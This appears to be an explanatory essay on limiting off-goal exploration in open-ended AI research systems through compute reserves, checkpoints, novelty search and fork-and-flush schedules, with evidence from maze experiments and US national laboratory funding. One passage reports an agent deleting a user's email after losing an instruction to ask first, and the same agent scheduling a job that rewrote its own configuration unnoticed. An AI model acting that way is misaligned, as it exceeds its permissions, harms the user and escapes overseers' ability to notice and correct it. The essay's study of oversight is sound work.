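# Exploration budgets and checkpoints for open-ended AI research systems

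## Why a research system may be allowed off its goal, and what a limit must do

An open-ended research system is an AI system that keeps generating its own questions and experiments, with no fixed end point. Its operators usually still have a goal for it, such as a better training algorithm, and want most of its compute to go toward that goal. But work that seemed unrelated to the goal at the time can produce useful results, and banning all such work would lose them. If the system can do this work without limit, nobody can predict how much compute it will use or what it will end up working on.

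Exploration budgets and checkpoints set limits between those extremes. An exploration budget is the most compute, time or money that may go to exploration. A checkpoint is a set point at which somebody reviews the work and decides whether to continue, redirect or stop it. Designers can reserve a fixed share of compute for exploration, hold human reviews at set intervals, spread money over a portfolio as funders of blue-sky research do, or follow a schedule that moves effort from exploring to exploiting as results come in. Few experiments have directly tested AI systems doing research unrelated to their goals, so the arguments for and against each design rely on evidence from search algorithms, AI research agents that work towards a fixed score, and human research funding.

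### What counts as open-ended

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes of The AI Scientist, a pipeline of language models. The pipeline proposes research ideas, writes and runs the code, writes a paper about the results and reviews that paper. In the focused mode, a person supplies a code template that reproduces a simple training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on the template, rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, discards any idea that closely resembles published work, and runs a plan of up to five experiments in order.

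The template-free mode starts without any code. The system drafts proposals that read like paper abstracts, writes its own programs, and runs the experiments as a tree search. It tries several variants in parallel, and a language model picks the promising ones to extend. The work has four stages, the first ending when a basic prototype runs and the second when the experiments stabilise. The third and fourth, which hold the main experiments and the ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), end when their allotted compute runs out.

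Lu and colleagues call this second mode open-ended. It is more open-ended than the first, but it still has a fixed end point. A user names the subfield, and a run finishes with a paper, typically after several hours to over 15. For their main test, a set of submissions to a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, they gave the system the workshop's theme and selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. One of the three resulting manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold, at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. So the system picks its own questions within limits that people set. It already has a rudimentary budget and a kind of checkpoint, since at the end of each stage a language model chooses one branch to carry forward and drops the rest. But the budget and checkpoints are there to organise the experiments, and a person need not look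 at any of them.

How would anyone tell that a system's output is open-ended, as opposed to merely endless? Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that depends on an observer. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces (they call them artifacts) is both novel and learnable. The observer has a statistical model that predicts artifacts from the ones already seen. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of the observer's prediction of the artifact at time $T$, when the observer has seen everything up to time $t$. Novelty means that for every $t$ and every later $T$ there is some $T'$ later still with

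$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that an observer who stopped learning at time $t$ would always have something harder to predict ahead. Learnability means that whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that a longer look at the past makes later artifacts easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, there is nothing new to learn. If the television keeps switching to arbitrary new distributions, its output stays novel, but it fails the second condition because earlier distributions don't help the observer predict the next one.

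This definition includes usefulness only through the observer's choice of error measure, which determines which features are worth predicting. It does not include the assigned goal, so a system could satisfy both conditions with a stream of intelligible results unrelated to what its owners asked for.

The observer also has limits. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles, who can no longer learn from the sequence after starting to forget the earlier ones. An artificial observer with a larger memory might find the same sequence open-ended long afterward, so they prioritize human observers where safety is concerned. Research can drift, meaning that it moves away from anything its overseers value or understand, while remaining orderly and productive by some other standard.

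### The stepping-stone argument

A stepping stone is a result that makes a later, more valuable result reachable, often without resembling it. The argument for letting a system depart from its goal rests on this idea. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) presents the best-known computational form of the argument.

1. Anyone searching for something ambitious needs a measure of progress, and the usual measure is closeness to the goal.
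2. The results that make the goal reachable need not be close to it. To get your fingers out of a woven finger trap you first push them together, which looks like getting more stuck.
3. A search that keeps only what scores well will throw such results away and settle on something that scores well and leads nowhere. This is deception: improving the score leads away from the best solution.
4. People can sometimes repair the measure by rewarding the intermediate steps, but only if they know what the steps are, and for ambitious goals they usually don't.
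5. So a search should keep some results simply because they differ from everything found before, and build on those. Difference stands in for the quality of being a stepping stone, which nobody can observe directly.

The argument depends heavily on step 4. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a companion paper by the same two authors, states as a general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative the gradient (the direction of improvement) it gives the search. If that is right, a research system with a modest goal needs few detours, and the pressure to permit them grows as the goal becomes more ambitious.

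Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that indicate the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm scores each network, copies and varies the best, and lets the networks grow more complex over the generations. Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of this algorithm that differed only in the score. In objective search, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In novelty search, a robot's score was the average distance from its finishing place to the nearest finishing places of other robots. The comparison covered both the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. In the third version, the scores were random.

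The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot could beat the dead end's score by going partway along the true route. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through regions with much worse scores before it could reach the goal. A later version of the hard maze had two walls removed, so that robots could wander off into empty space. The figures below are the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal.

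| Maze | Novelty search | Objective search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, objective search reached the goal every time but needed 56,334 evaluations on average, about three times as many as novelty search's 18,274. In the hard maze, where the score pointed the wrong way, objective search did no better than random selection. Novelty search also did better, though by a smaller margin, on a simulated two-legged robot whose goal was to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, it averaged 4.04 metres and objective search averaged 2.88.

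In a follow-up experiment, Lehman and Stanley redefined novelty so that two robots counted as different only if their distances from the goal differed. Robots at opposite ends of the maze could now count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. It performed well when they replaced exact positions with grid squares, though it slowed somewhat on the coarsest grids. The harm came from measuring novelty by the goal's own score, which merges possible stepping stones with dead ends. A research system that counted a result as new only when its score on the assigned task was new would presumably have a similar problem.

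### What the mazes leave open

It is tempting to read 39 against 3 as a verdict on how to run a laboratory. The last row of the table is the quickest corrective. With the outer walls gone, robots could score as novel by drifting off in slightly different directions, and they learned nothing about mazes by doing so. Novelty search then solved 5 runs in 100, which is not a significant improvement on 2. Research resembles the open maze more than the closed one, since there is no shortage of questions that are new and lead nowhere. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, describe the general problem: when the space of possible behaviours is large, novelty search can spend most of its resources in regions that will never lead to promising solutions. They favour adding the goal's score back in to focus the search. (Objective search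 did badly in the open maze too, so the result is no argument for staying on the goal either.)

A second difficulty is that the experimenters knew what kind of difference mattered. They compared robots by where they finished, and the task was to finish in the right place. Meyerson and Miikkulainen note that designers usually choose a measure of behaviour that lines up with the goal, as final position does in a maze and final orientation would not. So although novelty search itself doesn't use the goal, its designers used a fair amount of knowledge about the goal to set it up. Nobody has an equivalent measure for research in general.

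The mazes also make success easy to recognise, because the program checks after every trial whether the robot finished within five units of the goal. In research, it may take years to see what an unplanned result is worth. The payoff lag is the time or compute between starting a line of research and being able to see what it is worth. In the mazes, it is close to zero once the right robot exists. The design also doesn't show how much of the supply of evaluations should go to exploration, because each version got all of it and no run tried a split such as 90 to 10.

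Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the experiments are not evidence of how often, or how badly, real research goals are deceptive. They warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than objective search, and suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them. The experiments do show that on some problems, a search guided by the goal nearly always fails and one that makes no use of the goal nearly always succeeds. That makes a blanket ban on detours look unwise, but it isn't enough to set the size of an exploration budget.

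The history of AI offers some support from actual research. Deep neural networks looked unpromising to much of the field for many years, while the field kept several rival schools going. But this example was chosen with hindsight, and the many schools that led to nothing don't get cited.

### The case for control

That historical example comes from a paper about the dangers of open-ended search. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that creativity and control are in tension in such search. Lehman co-invented novelty search, so the argument does not come from opponents of the method.

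They argue that the designer of an open-ended search influences its outcome only indirectly. In an ordinary search, somebody who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and can only guess that they will lead to something valuable. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence appeared along the way. If the search produces agents that learn, the designer's influence is even less direct, because those agents acquire drives of their own. Hunger, for instance, once kept people alive, but in rich countries overeating now kills more people than starvation. At each of these steps, the outcome can depart from the designer's intention. The designer's role is therefore closer to that of an economic regulator or a research funder than to that of an engineer specifying a product.

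Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the choice with two imaginary societies pursuing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. This society will discover more, including methods of harm that it should not have published. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may share, which seems too restrictive to allow much progress. The paper's evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations, and their paper is best read as a statement of the problem.

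Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, sharpen one part of it: why a safety check made today may not cover what the system produces later. They take over the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues and add a term for harm. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that an artifact $A$ does and $M_t$ the observer's state of knowledge at time $t$. The estimated risk of an artifact at a later time $t'$ is

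$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is no greater than some threshold $\epsilon$. The check fails to carry over when there are times $t < t' < t^*$ with $R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon$ and $R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$. In words, the reviewer clears one artifact, and a later one from the same system carries more risk than the reviewer would accept.

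Taken alone, that is a modest statement, true of any process that sometimes turns dangerous. The novelty condition makes it stronger. For a reviewer whose knowledge stops at time $t$, there is always a later result that is harder to predict, so the sample the reviewer judged becomes a poorer guide as the system continues. The later results may be harmless, as many surprising results are, but approval still needs an expiry date. The definition doesn't indicate how long approval should last.

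The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite concern OpenClaw, an AI agent program. In one, a routine that compresses the agent's working memory dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting a user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour. These are anecdotes, and neither agent was doing open-ended research. The second incident is still relevant because a limit can shorten the time a system runs unnoticed.

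Sheth and colleagues also propose a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety. Speed is the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system keeps within its constraints and avoids harm. They claim that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse, but they argue for this without measuring it. Their only numerical example is OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Without a slower or less varied registry for comparison, the example cannot show that speed or novelty caused them.

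The strong version of the claim is also doubtful, because a badly run system could adopt better monitoring and become safer without working more slowly or producing less novel work. At most, the trilemma applies to a system that already does as well as it can, and nobody knows how near any present system is to that point. The weaker version is that fast, surprising work tends to get less review because reviewing surprising work takes time. This is plausible, and it is enough to support the argument for checkpoints. It doesn't settle how much speed or novelty must be given up for a given amount of safety. Sheth and colleagues expect this tradeoff to vary with the stakes, with more freedom for art and games than for drug discovery, and they suggest budgets on novelty and complexity as one way to set it.

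### Two kinds of exploration and two yardsticks

The word exploration covers two activities that call for different limits. Within-goal exploration means trying different approaches to one assigned goal and judging them all by the same score. The tree search in The AI Scientist is mostly of this kind. The system tries many versions of an experiment, and a language model compares them on measures such as performance and the behaviour of the training run. Goal-unrelated exploration is work whose value cannot be measured by the assigned goal's score at the time the work is done. For example, an agent assigned to speed up a training algorithm might spend a week studying why two unrelated networks make the same mistakes.

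The difference matters because most experiments on AI research agents concern only within-goal exploration. They can show whether an agent should try more approaches before settling on one, but not whether it should ever work on something else, because their scoring gives no credit for other work. The maze experiments fall between within-goal and goal-unrelated exploration. Novelty search resembles goal-unrelated work in that it rewards robots without regard to the goal, but the program then checks every robot against the one goal and stops at the first success.

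Any limit on goal-unrelated exploration should be judged on two criteria, discovery and control. Discovery is the chance of finding stepping stones. Control is how much can be spent, or go wrong, before a person can intervene; the smaller that amount, the better the control. Compute can be controlled by counting it, but a tight budget gives only weak protection against harm that takes little compute, such as an agent deleting a mailbox.

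### A small numerical model

A simple calculation helps show how the yardsticks conflict. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of compute, and each unit it spends on its assigned goal returns 1 unit of value. If it spends all its compute on the goal, it returns 1,000 units of value. It may also start off-goal lines of research, where a line is a connected series of experiments that its overseers fund, continue or stop as a whole. Each line has three stages, and each stage takes 10 units of compute. One line in 20 is a stepping stone, and the rest return nothing. Overseers can't tell which lines are stepping stones until the third stage ends.

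Let a stepping stone be worth $V$. A line then returns $V/20$ on average and costs 30 units, which would have earned 30 if the system had spent them on the goal. Exploration pays on average when

$$\frac{V}{20} > 30, \quad \text{that is, when } V > 600.$$

On average, the system has to spend 600 units on 20 lines to find one stepping stone. That is 60% of everything it could gain by staying on its goal. In this model, therefore, only large results justify exploration, not mildly useful by-products. The outcome also depends a good deal on luck, since 20 lines in a row turn up nothing about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

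The numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic and not based on measurements of a real research system. The threshold depends heavily on the guess about how common stepping stones are. If they occurred in one line in 100 instead of one in 20, a stepping stone would have to be worth more than 3,000 units, three times what the whole budget earns on the goal.

The model's simplifications bias the result in both directions. It assumes steady returns on the goal, which favours goal-directed work, because in a deceptive problem those returns stop, as they did for objective search in the hard maze. It counts the 19 failed lines as worthless, which undervalues exploration, since failures can yield useful information. But it also assumes that somebody recognises a stepping stone as soon as its third stage ends, which favours exploration. The model leaves out harm, so it measures only control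 over spending.

Even so, the example shows that a limit must let each off-goal line run long enough to show its value, and must also restrict spending across all such lines. A rule that stops every line after 20 units risks less on each one but finds no stepping stones, because a line's value shows only at 30 units. A rule that allows 30 units per line, with no cap on the number of lines, preserves the one-in-20 chance each time. But it also lets the system run 33 lines in a row and spend 990 of its 1,000 units before anyone has occasion to object.

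## Reserving a fixed share of compute

The simplest way to rule out such a run of 33 lines is to decide beforehand how much compute off-goal work may use. The operator reserves a percentage of the total for lines the system chooses itself, without having to predict which will succeed, and the rest goes to the assigned goal. The percentage stays the same whatever the exploration finds (shares that adapt to results are a separate design).

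### What the percentage leaves open

A rule such as "15% for exploration" leaves several things undecided, including who sets the number. If the system can change its own share, the share doesn't limit it. Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a programme through which US national laboratories fund research they choose themselves, divides control among three parties. Under the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*, Congress sets a range for the national security laboratories of 5% to 7% of the money the Department of Energy gives them for national security work. The Secretary of Energy provides a specific amount within that range, and each laboratory's director selects the projects but cannot enlarge the budget. An AI research system could likewise select the projects while its operators set the range and the amount.

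That range sets both a maximum and a minimum. The maximum keeps exploration from taking too much compute from the main goal. The minimum is needed because operators with a deadline will be tempted to cut work that shows no return yet, and a rule of "up to 15%" would let them cut it entirely. But a minimum also forces the system to use the compute when it has no promising ideas, or when stepping stones aren't worth enough. If a stepping stone in the model is worth only 400 units, each line returns 20 units on average and uses 30, so a compulsory 15% loses 50 units on average.

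The accounting period can matter as much as the percentage. Suppose the share is 15% of the model's 1,000 units. Counted over the whole run, that is 150 units, enough for five lines of 30 units each. If the operator instead counts it by quarter, each line must fit within one quarter's allowance, and unspent compute lapses, then each allowance is 37.5 units. That is enough for one line, with 7.5 units left over, so the system completes four lines. With ten periods, each allowance is only 15 units and the system never completes a line, although the operator has nominally reserved 150 units.

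Carrying unused compute forward fixes this but gives up some control. A system that saves its allowance for nine periods could use all 150 units in the tenth, before anyone notices what it is working on. A cap on savings prevents most of this risk. If the system can hold no more than 30 units at a time, it can start a line every second period and complete all five, without ever having enough compute for more than one line at once.

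The amount reserved by a fixed percentage also grows with the total. If the operator gives the system ten times the compute, a 15% share becomes 1,500 units and 50 lines, and the overseers have ten times as much unplanned work to understand. An operator who cares mainly about what people can oversee might prefer to fix the absolute amount, or to let the share shrink as the total grows. All of these options require a reliable way to meter compute use, which is a separate problem.

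### What a share buys in the model

If each line takes 30 units of compute and one line in 20 yields a stepping stone, the chance that $n$ completed lines include at least one stepping stone is $1 - 0.95^n$. The last column below shows the compute taken from the goal, whether or not the exploration finds anything.

| Share of compute | Lines completed | Chance of at least one stepping stone | Certain cost |
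|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 15% | 5 | 22.6% | 150 |
| 30% | 10 | 40.1% | 300 |
| 60% | 20 | 64.2% | 600 |

The 2% share is the worst option in the table. Any share under 3% is too small to complete even one line, so it uses compute with no chance of finding anything. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how much compute a line needs. If lines turned out to need 60 units instead of 30, the 15% share would complete two of them instead of five, and the chance of finding a stepping stone would fall from 22.6% to 9.8%.

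Above the minimum, each additional 150 units of compute adds less to the chance of finding something. The first 150 add 22.6 percentage points, the second 17.5, the third 13.5 and the fourth 10.5. The gains shrink because it becomes more likely that an earlier line has already succeeded.

Whether that matters depends on how much a second stepping stone is worth. The average number of stepping stones keeps rising in proportion to the compute, at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the three larger shares. If each stepping stone is worth the full $V$, every unit of exploration compute has the same expected return, so an operator interested only in the average would devote either all or none of the compute to exploration, depending on whether $V$ is above or below 600. An intermediate share makes sense only if returns diminish somewhere or the operator dislikes risk.

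One way to get there is to suppose that only the first stepping stone counts, perhaps because the system can pursue just one new direction. The $n$th line then helps only if the previous $n-1$ found nothing, and it is worth running as long as

$$\frac{V}{20}\times 0.95^{\,n-1} > 30.$$

For $V = 1{,}000$ this holds up to the tenth line, so the best share is 30%. The best share is 15% at $V = 750$ and 60% at $V = 1{,}600$. Slightly more than doubling the value of a stepping stone therefore raises the best share from 15% to 60%, and nobody can estimate the value of an undiscovered result to within a factor of two.

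Setting the share somewhat too low loses fairly little. With $V = 1{,}000$, the best share, 30%, gains 101 units on average over doing no exploration. Half that share gains 76 units, and double gains 42. In this version of the model, an operator who is unsure should favor the smaller share, provided it is still enough for complete lines.

Rarer stepping stones have a larger effect. At one in 100 lines, the chances for the 15%, 30% and 60% shares drop to 4.9%, 9.6% and 18.2%, while the compute reserved stays the same. A fixed share helps with control because its limit is certain. With a 15% ceiling, off-goal work can never use more than 150 units, however the system behaves.

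### Fixed mixtures of novelty and the goal's score

Evolutionary search has the longest experimental record of fixed proportions, but most of that record concerns a weight in the score and not a share of compute. Cuccu and Gomez proposed the usual version in 2011, as a way to sustain diversity while improving on ordinary objective search. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, set out their formula for scoring each candidate $i$:

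$$\text{score}(i) = (1-\rho)\,\overline{\text{fit}}(i) + \rho\,\overline{\text{nov}}(i).$$

Here $\overline{\text{fit}}$ is the candidate's score on the goal and $\overline{\text{nov}}$ is its novelty, both rescaled so that the lowest value in the current population is 0 and the highest is 1. The weight $\rho$ runs from 0 (only the goal counts) to 1 (only novelty counts), and experimenters usually choose it by trial and error.

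A 15% weight on novelty and a 15% reserve have different effects. Suppose one candidate is the most novel in the population but the worst at the goal, and a conventional candidate has a goal score of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.2. At $\rho = 0.15$ the novel candidate scores 0.15 and the conventional one 0.71, so the search ranks the conventional one higher. The two tie at $\rho = 0.5$, and at $\rho = 0.75$ the novel candidate scores 0.75 against 0.35. A reserve of 15% of the compute could have gone to more work on the novel candidate regardless of its goal score. A weight that works well in these experiments therefore doesn't indicate how large a reserve should be, but the experiments can show whether one fixed proportion suits many problems.

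Gomes, Urbano and Christensen tested the mixture on a simulated swarm of five robots that had to share a battery charger that could hold only one robot at a time. The objective score depended mostly on how many robots were still alive at the end. Objective search did badly. It came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never produced a swarm in which even one robot reliably survived. Some runs settled on robots that barely moved, which saved energy and raised the score slightly but made the charger harder to find. In others, one robot occupied the charger until the rest died.

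Novelty search's success depended on how the program measured differences between swarms. When it compared only the number of survivors and their average energy, novelty search consistently found swarms in which four or five robots survived. When it also compared the robots' speed and their distance from the charger, the search kept finding new combinations of these in swarms that mostly died. The experimenters tried giving novelty 25%, 50% and 75% of the weight, with the rest going to the goal's score, and settled on 75%. That mixture roughly matched pure novelty search in the first case and clearly beat it in the second, so including the goal's score helped when swarms could be new in many irrelevant ways.

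The preferred weight did not carry over to mazes. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared several combinations on six mazes, ranging from a deceptive one, where most of the space lay on the way to the goal, to an open one, where 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant. A 50% novelty weight solved the mazes significantly more often than a 75% weight, which offered little benefit over novelty alone. Earlier experiments had favoured weights from 50% to 80%, and Gomes and colleagues caution that the best weight may depend on the task. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that uses the same formula, gives a second-hand figure of 0.4 to 0.9 for the best range in Cuccu and Gomez's own experiments.

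Another method treats novelty and the goal's score as two separate objectives instead of adding them together, so it needs no weight. In the six mazes, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the 50% mixture, the best fixed weight, and it explored the space more evenly. This weakens the case for searching for the right weight, at least where a program can score thousands of candidates with little compute.

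The design closest to a true reserve in this literature selects half the population for novelty and the other half for the goal's score. Gomes and colleagues describe it but leave it out of their comparison. Every mixture that did well in these experiments put at least half of the weight on novelty, and experimenters had mostly chosen the tasks because they mislead search guided by the goal's score. This evidence can't establish whether 5% or 15% of a research system's compute would be enough.

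### Idea basins and fork-and-flush

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed exploration schedule on AI research agents. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly edits a program, runs it and submits it for a score, over hours or days. All the exploration is within-goal.

They first ran the same agent eight times on the same programming-contest problem. The runs levelled off at final scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and further compute did little to close the gaps. To find out why, they compared the programs the runs submitted. A language model rewrote each program as a plain specification, so that coding style would not affect the comparison, and then judged which of two programs was closer in approach to a third. They used thousands of these judgements to place the programs on a two-dimensional map. Submissions from one run tended to cluster in one region, which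 they call an idea basin. The agent settles on an approach early and then spends most of its effort refining it.

The map depends on one language model's judgements of similarity, and the same model wrote all the specifications. The map does contain real structure, since across five tasks it correctly predicted 85% of the judgements that Cai and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for chance and 56% for a rule based only on which run each program came from. On a job-scheduling task the basins overlapped heavily, and Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions about basins from that task.

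Their remedy works on a fixed timetable:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each spends about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until the run has used 33% of its budget.
3. The controlling program copies the leader's files to four new agents (the fork) but gives them none of its conversation history (the flush). Each spends about 6% of the budget. The highest scorer becomes the new leader, and the program discards the other three branches.
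4. The new leader works alone until 66% of the budget is gone. The program then repeats step 3, and the last leader spends what remains.

An agent that can read its predecessor's reasoning tends to continue along the same path. The flush leaves it only the files, so it has to work out for itself what to do with them.

Cai and colleagues compared this with a single uninterrupted run and with best-of-four, in which four independent runs each get a quarter of the budget and the best result counts. The 13 tasks included packing shapes into a rectangle, breaking a family of encryption problems, locating a source of groundwater contamination and training a very small image classifier. Budgets ranged from about $60 to $1,000 per run. To average across tasks, they rescaled each task's scores to between 0 and 1.

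| Method | Average normalised score | Budget spent on discarded branches or runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.47 | 0% |
| Best-of-four | 0.54 | 75% |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | about 54% |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was the encryption task, where the single run solved an average of 155.3 of 200 problems and fork-and-flush solved 144.6. Fork-and-flush was also more consistent from run to run on most tasks.

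The 66% gain over a single run (0.78 against 0.47) often overstates the improvement on individual tasks. After rescaling, a small improvement counts as much as a doubling if it covers most of the spread on that task. The raw average rose only from 72.59 to 72.81 on one facility-layout task, but from 23.71 to 57.46 on a contest problem called AHC014 and from 24.60 to 49.52 on a task of putting 1,000 elements into the best order. Five fork-and-flush runs per task (four for the image classifier) are also a small sample when runs vary this much. The consistent direction across tasks is better evidence than the size of the average gain.

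Exploration takes 72% of the compute budget, in three rounds of four branches at 6% each. The rounds run from 0% to 24%, 33% to 57%, and 66% to 90% of the budget. The leader works alone for 9% after each of the first two rounds and 10% after the last, or 28% in total. Each round's winning branch becomes the new trunk of the run, so only the other three are lost. Across the three rounds, the lost branches account for 54% of the budget.

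The appendix on schedule design also gives a figure of roughly 6% per branch, described as enough to develop a new idea while leaving room for several rounds. It mentions development runs with only one mid-run round, at 50% of the budget. According to a later appendix, some runs on the image classifier and on a program-optimisation task used this shorter schedule, although the main text describes three rounds for every run. With branches of the same size, the shorter schedule would put 48% of the budget into exploration and discard 36%. The two-round and one-round schedules both beat the single run on all six tasks where Cai and colleagues tried them. The two-round schedule did better on four and the one-round schedule on two, though some of the averages come from as few as one run. So the exact schedule may not matter much, but nobody has varied the share systematically while holding everything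 else constant.

The fixed timetable also has a practical advantage. Cai and colleagues first tried to start a round whenever progress stalled, but in 15 of 25 development runs the trigger never fired before the budget ran out, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting the clock. An agent stuck in a basin can keep improving slightly for a long time. If the program spends the reserve at set times, no one has to recognise that the agent is stuck. The agent doesn't have to cooperate either, because the agents never learned how large the budget was or how much of it remained.

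Part of the benefit does not require a compute reserve. Cai and colleagues tested flushing and forking separately on 11 of the tasks. The single run scored 0.45, flushing alone 0.55, forking alone 0.57, and both together 0.71. Flushing alone periodically clears the conversation of one continuing agent, so it discards no branches, and it still raised the score by 0.10, compared with 0.26 for both together. On AHC014, neither method helped much alone (averages of 23.04 and 24.59, against 23.71 for the single run), but together they more than doubled the score. An operator short of compute could reasonably start with flushing.

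These budgets count only the language model's tokens. The solvers and training jobs that the agents launch use no credits, though they take up most of the running time. Equal budgets therefore don't mean equal machine time, and 72% is a share of tokens. For research that mainly trains models, the share of compute could be quite different.

Exploration also helps more on some tasks than on others. Cai and colleagues gave three smaller models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables and measured how much repeated attempts differed. The attempts agreed when the puzzle was very easy or hopelessly hard, and differed most when the model got about halfway from random guessing to the result of a strong conventional solver. Forking chooses among differing attempts, so it can help little at either extreme. A share of compute that is useful on a task at the edge of a system's ability may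 achieve nothing on one that the system always solves.

The selection rule is the most serious limit for anyone who wants to permit work unrelated to the goal. At the end of each round, the program keeps the branch with the best score on the assigned task. It would discard a branch that found something valuable for another purpose in favor of one that improved the score slightly. It would also discard a stepping stone towards the assigned goal if the benefit took longer than 6% of the budget to appear.

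Telling a system that its results may get worse at first has little effect when the selection rule rewards only quick gains. In each mid-run round, the prompts told two of the four agents to choose a fundamentally different approach and explicitly allowed them to let the result get worse before it got better. The program then judged all four agents by the highest score each had reached. An instructed agent won 81 of 178 such rounds, or 46%, against the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or followed it and gained nothing. Some may also have taken the permission seriously and run out of budget while their results were still worse.

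An operator who wanted to use the same machinery for exploration unrelated to the goal would have to exempt part of the reserve from the score and judge it some other way. The 54% that went to discarded branches would be an obvious place to start, but someone would have to review those branches.

### Fixed shares at the US national laboratories

Research institutions have reserved shares of their budgets for work outside their assigned programmes for decades. Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), at the U.S. Department of Energy, is one of the better documented cases because Congress set the share in law and requires an annual account of the spending. Congress authorised the programme for laboratories with national security funding in 1990. Until 2015, the law on those laboratories set a ceiling of 6% and no floor. The current U.S. Code provision sets a floor of 5% and a ceiling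 of 7%. For the department's laboratories more broadly, an appropriation act set a ceiling of 8% in 2009, and another lowered it to 6% in 2014. Weapons production plants and the Nevada test site have a ceiling of 4% under the 2009 act.

The work is freer than ordinary programme research, but it must still serve a purpose. For the national security laboratories, the law defines it as creative and innovative research that the director selects to maintain the laboratory's vitality "in defense-related scientific disciplines". Congress asks for the annual account partly to assess how far the work supports the department's national security mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports* page. At Argonne National Laboratory, researchers submit proposals for peer review, according to Sullivan (2025), in *2024 LDRD Annual Report*. The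 reserve therefore guarantees money for unplanned work, but people still decide which work gets it, which is much more selective than letting an AI system use its share without review.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories spent $872.34 million on 2,485 Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) projects in fiscal year 2023, according to the department's *Report on Laboratory Directed Research and Development at the DOE National Laboratories* (2024). The report of the same title for fiscal year 2024 (2026) lists 2,649 projects and $986.33 million. For 2025, the *Report on LDRD at the DOE National Laboratories* (2026) lists 2,648 projects and $1.01 billion. From 2023 to 2025, total spending rose by 16% while the number of projects rose by less than 7%, so the average cost of a project rose from about $350,000 to about $380,000.

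These official cost figures show that an institution can track a reserve of this kind on a very large scale. They don't measure discovery, because the number of projects is only the number of attempts.

A share as small as 5% to 7% can be useful at the national laboratories partly because they have thousands of projects going at once, so even a low rate of success would produce something every year. In the model, that share would come to 50 to 70 units, enough for one or two lines and at best a 9.8% chance of a stepping stone. The odds depend on how many complete lines the share can support, so the percentage used by a billion-dollar programme is the wrong guide for one modest run.

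The laboratories tend to offer examples as evidence of what the money produces. The cover of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY24 Annual Report* shows PHOENIX, a portable X-ray imaging system that won an R&D 100 Award. The laboratory traces it to two LDRD projects, which appear from their reference numbers to have started in 2018 and 2021. If so, PHOENIX took several years and more than one grant to get from first project to award, which makes the first project a plausible example of a stepping stone.

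But a laboratory chooses the cover of its annual report from its successes. If one LDRD project in 20 led to something notable, the 2,648 projects of 2025 would produce about 132 successes. If only one in 100 did, they would still produce about 26, enough for many years of covers. The case for a reserve is much stronger at the higher rate, but a reader of the annual reports would have trouble telling which rate was the true one. Finding out would require following all of a year's projects, including the failures, for long enough to see what became of them.

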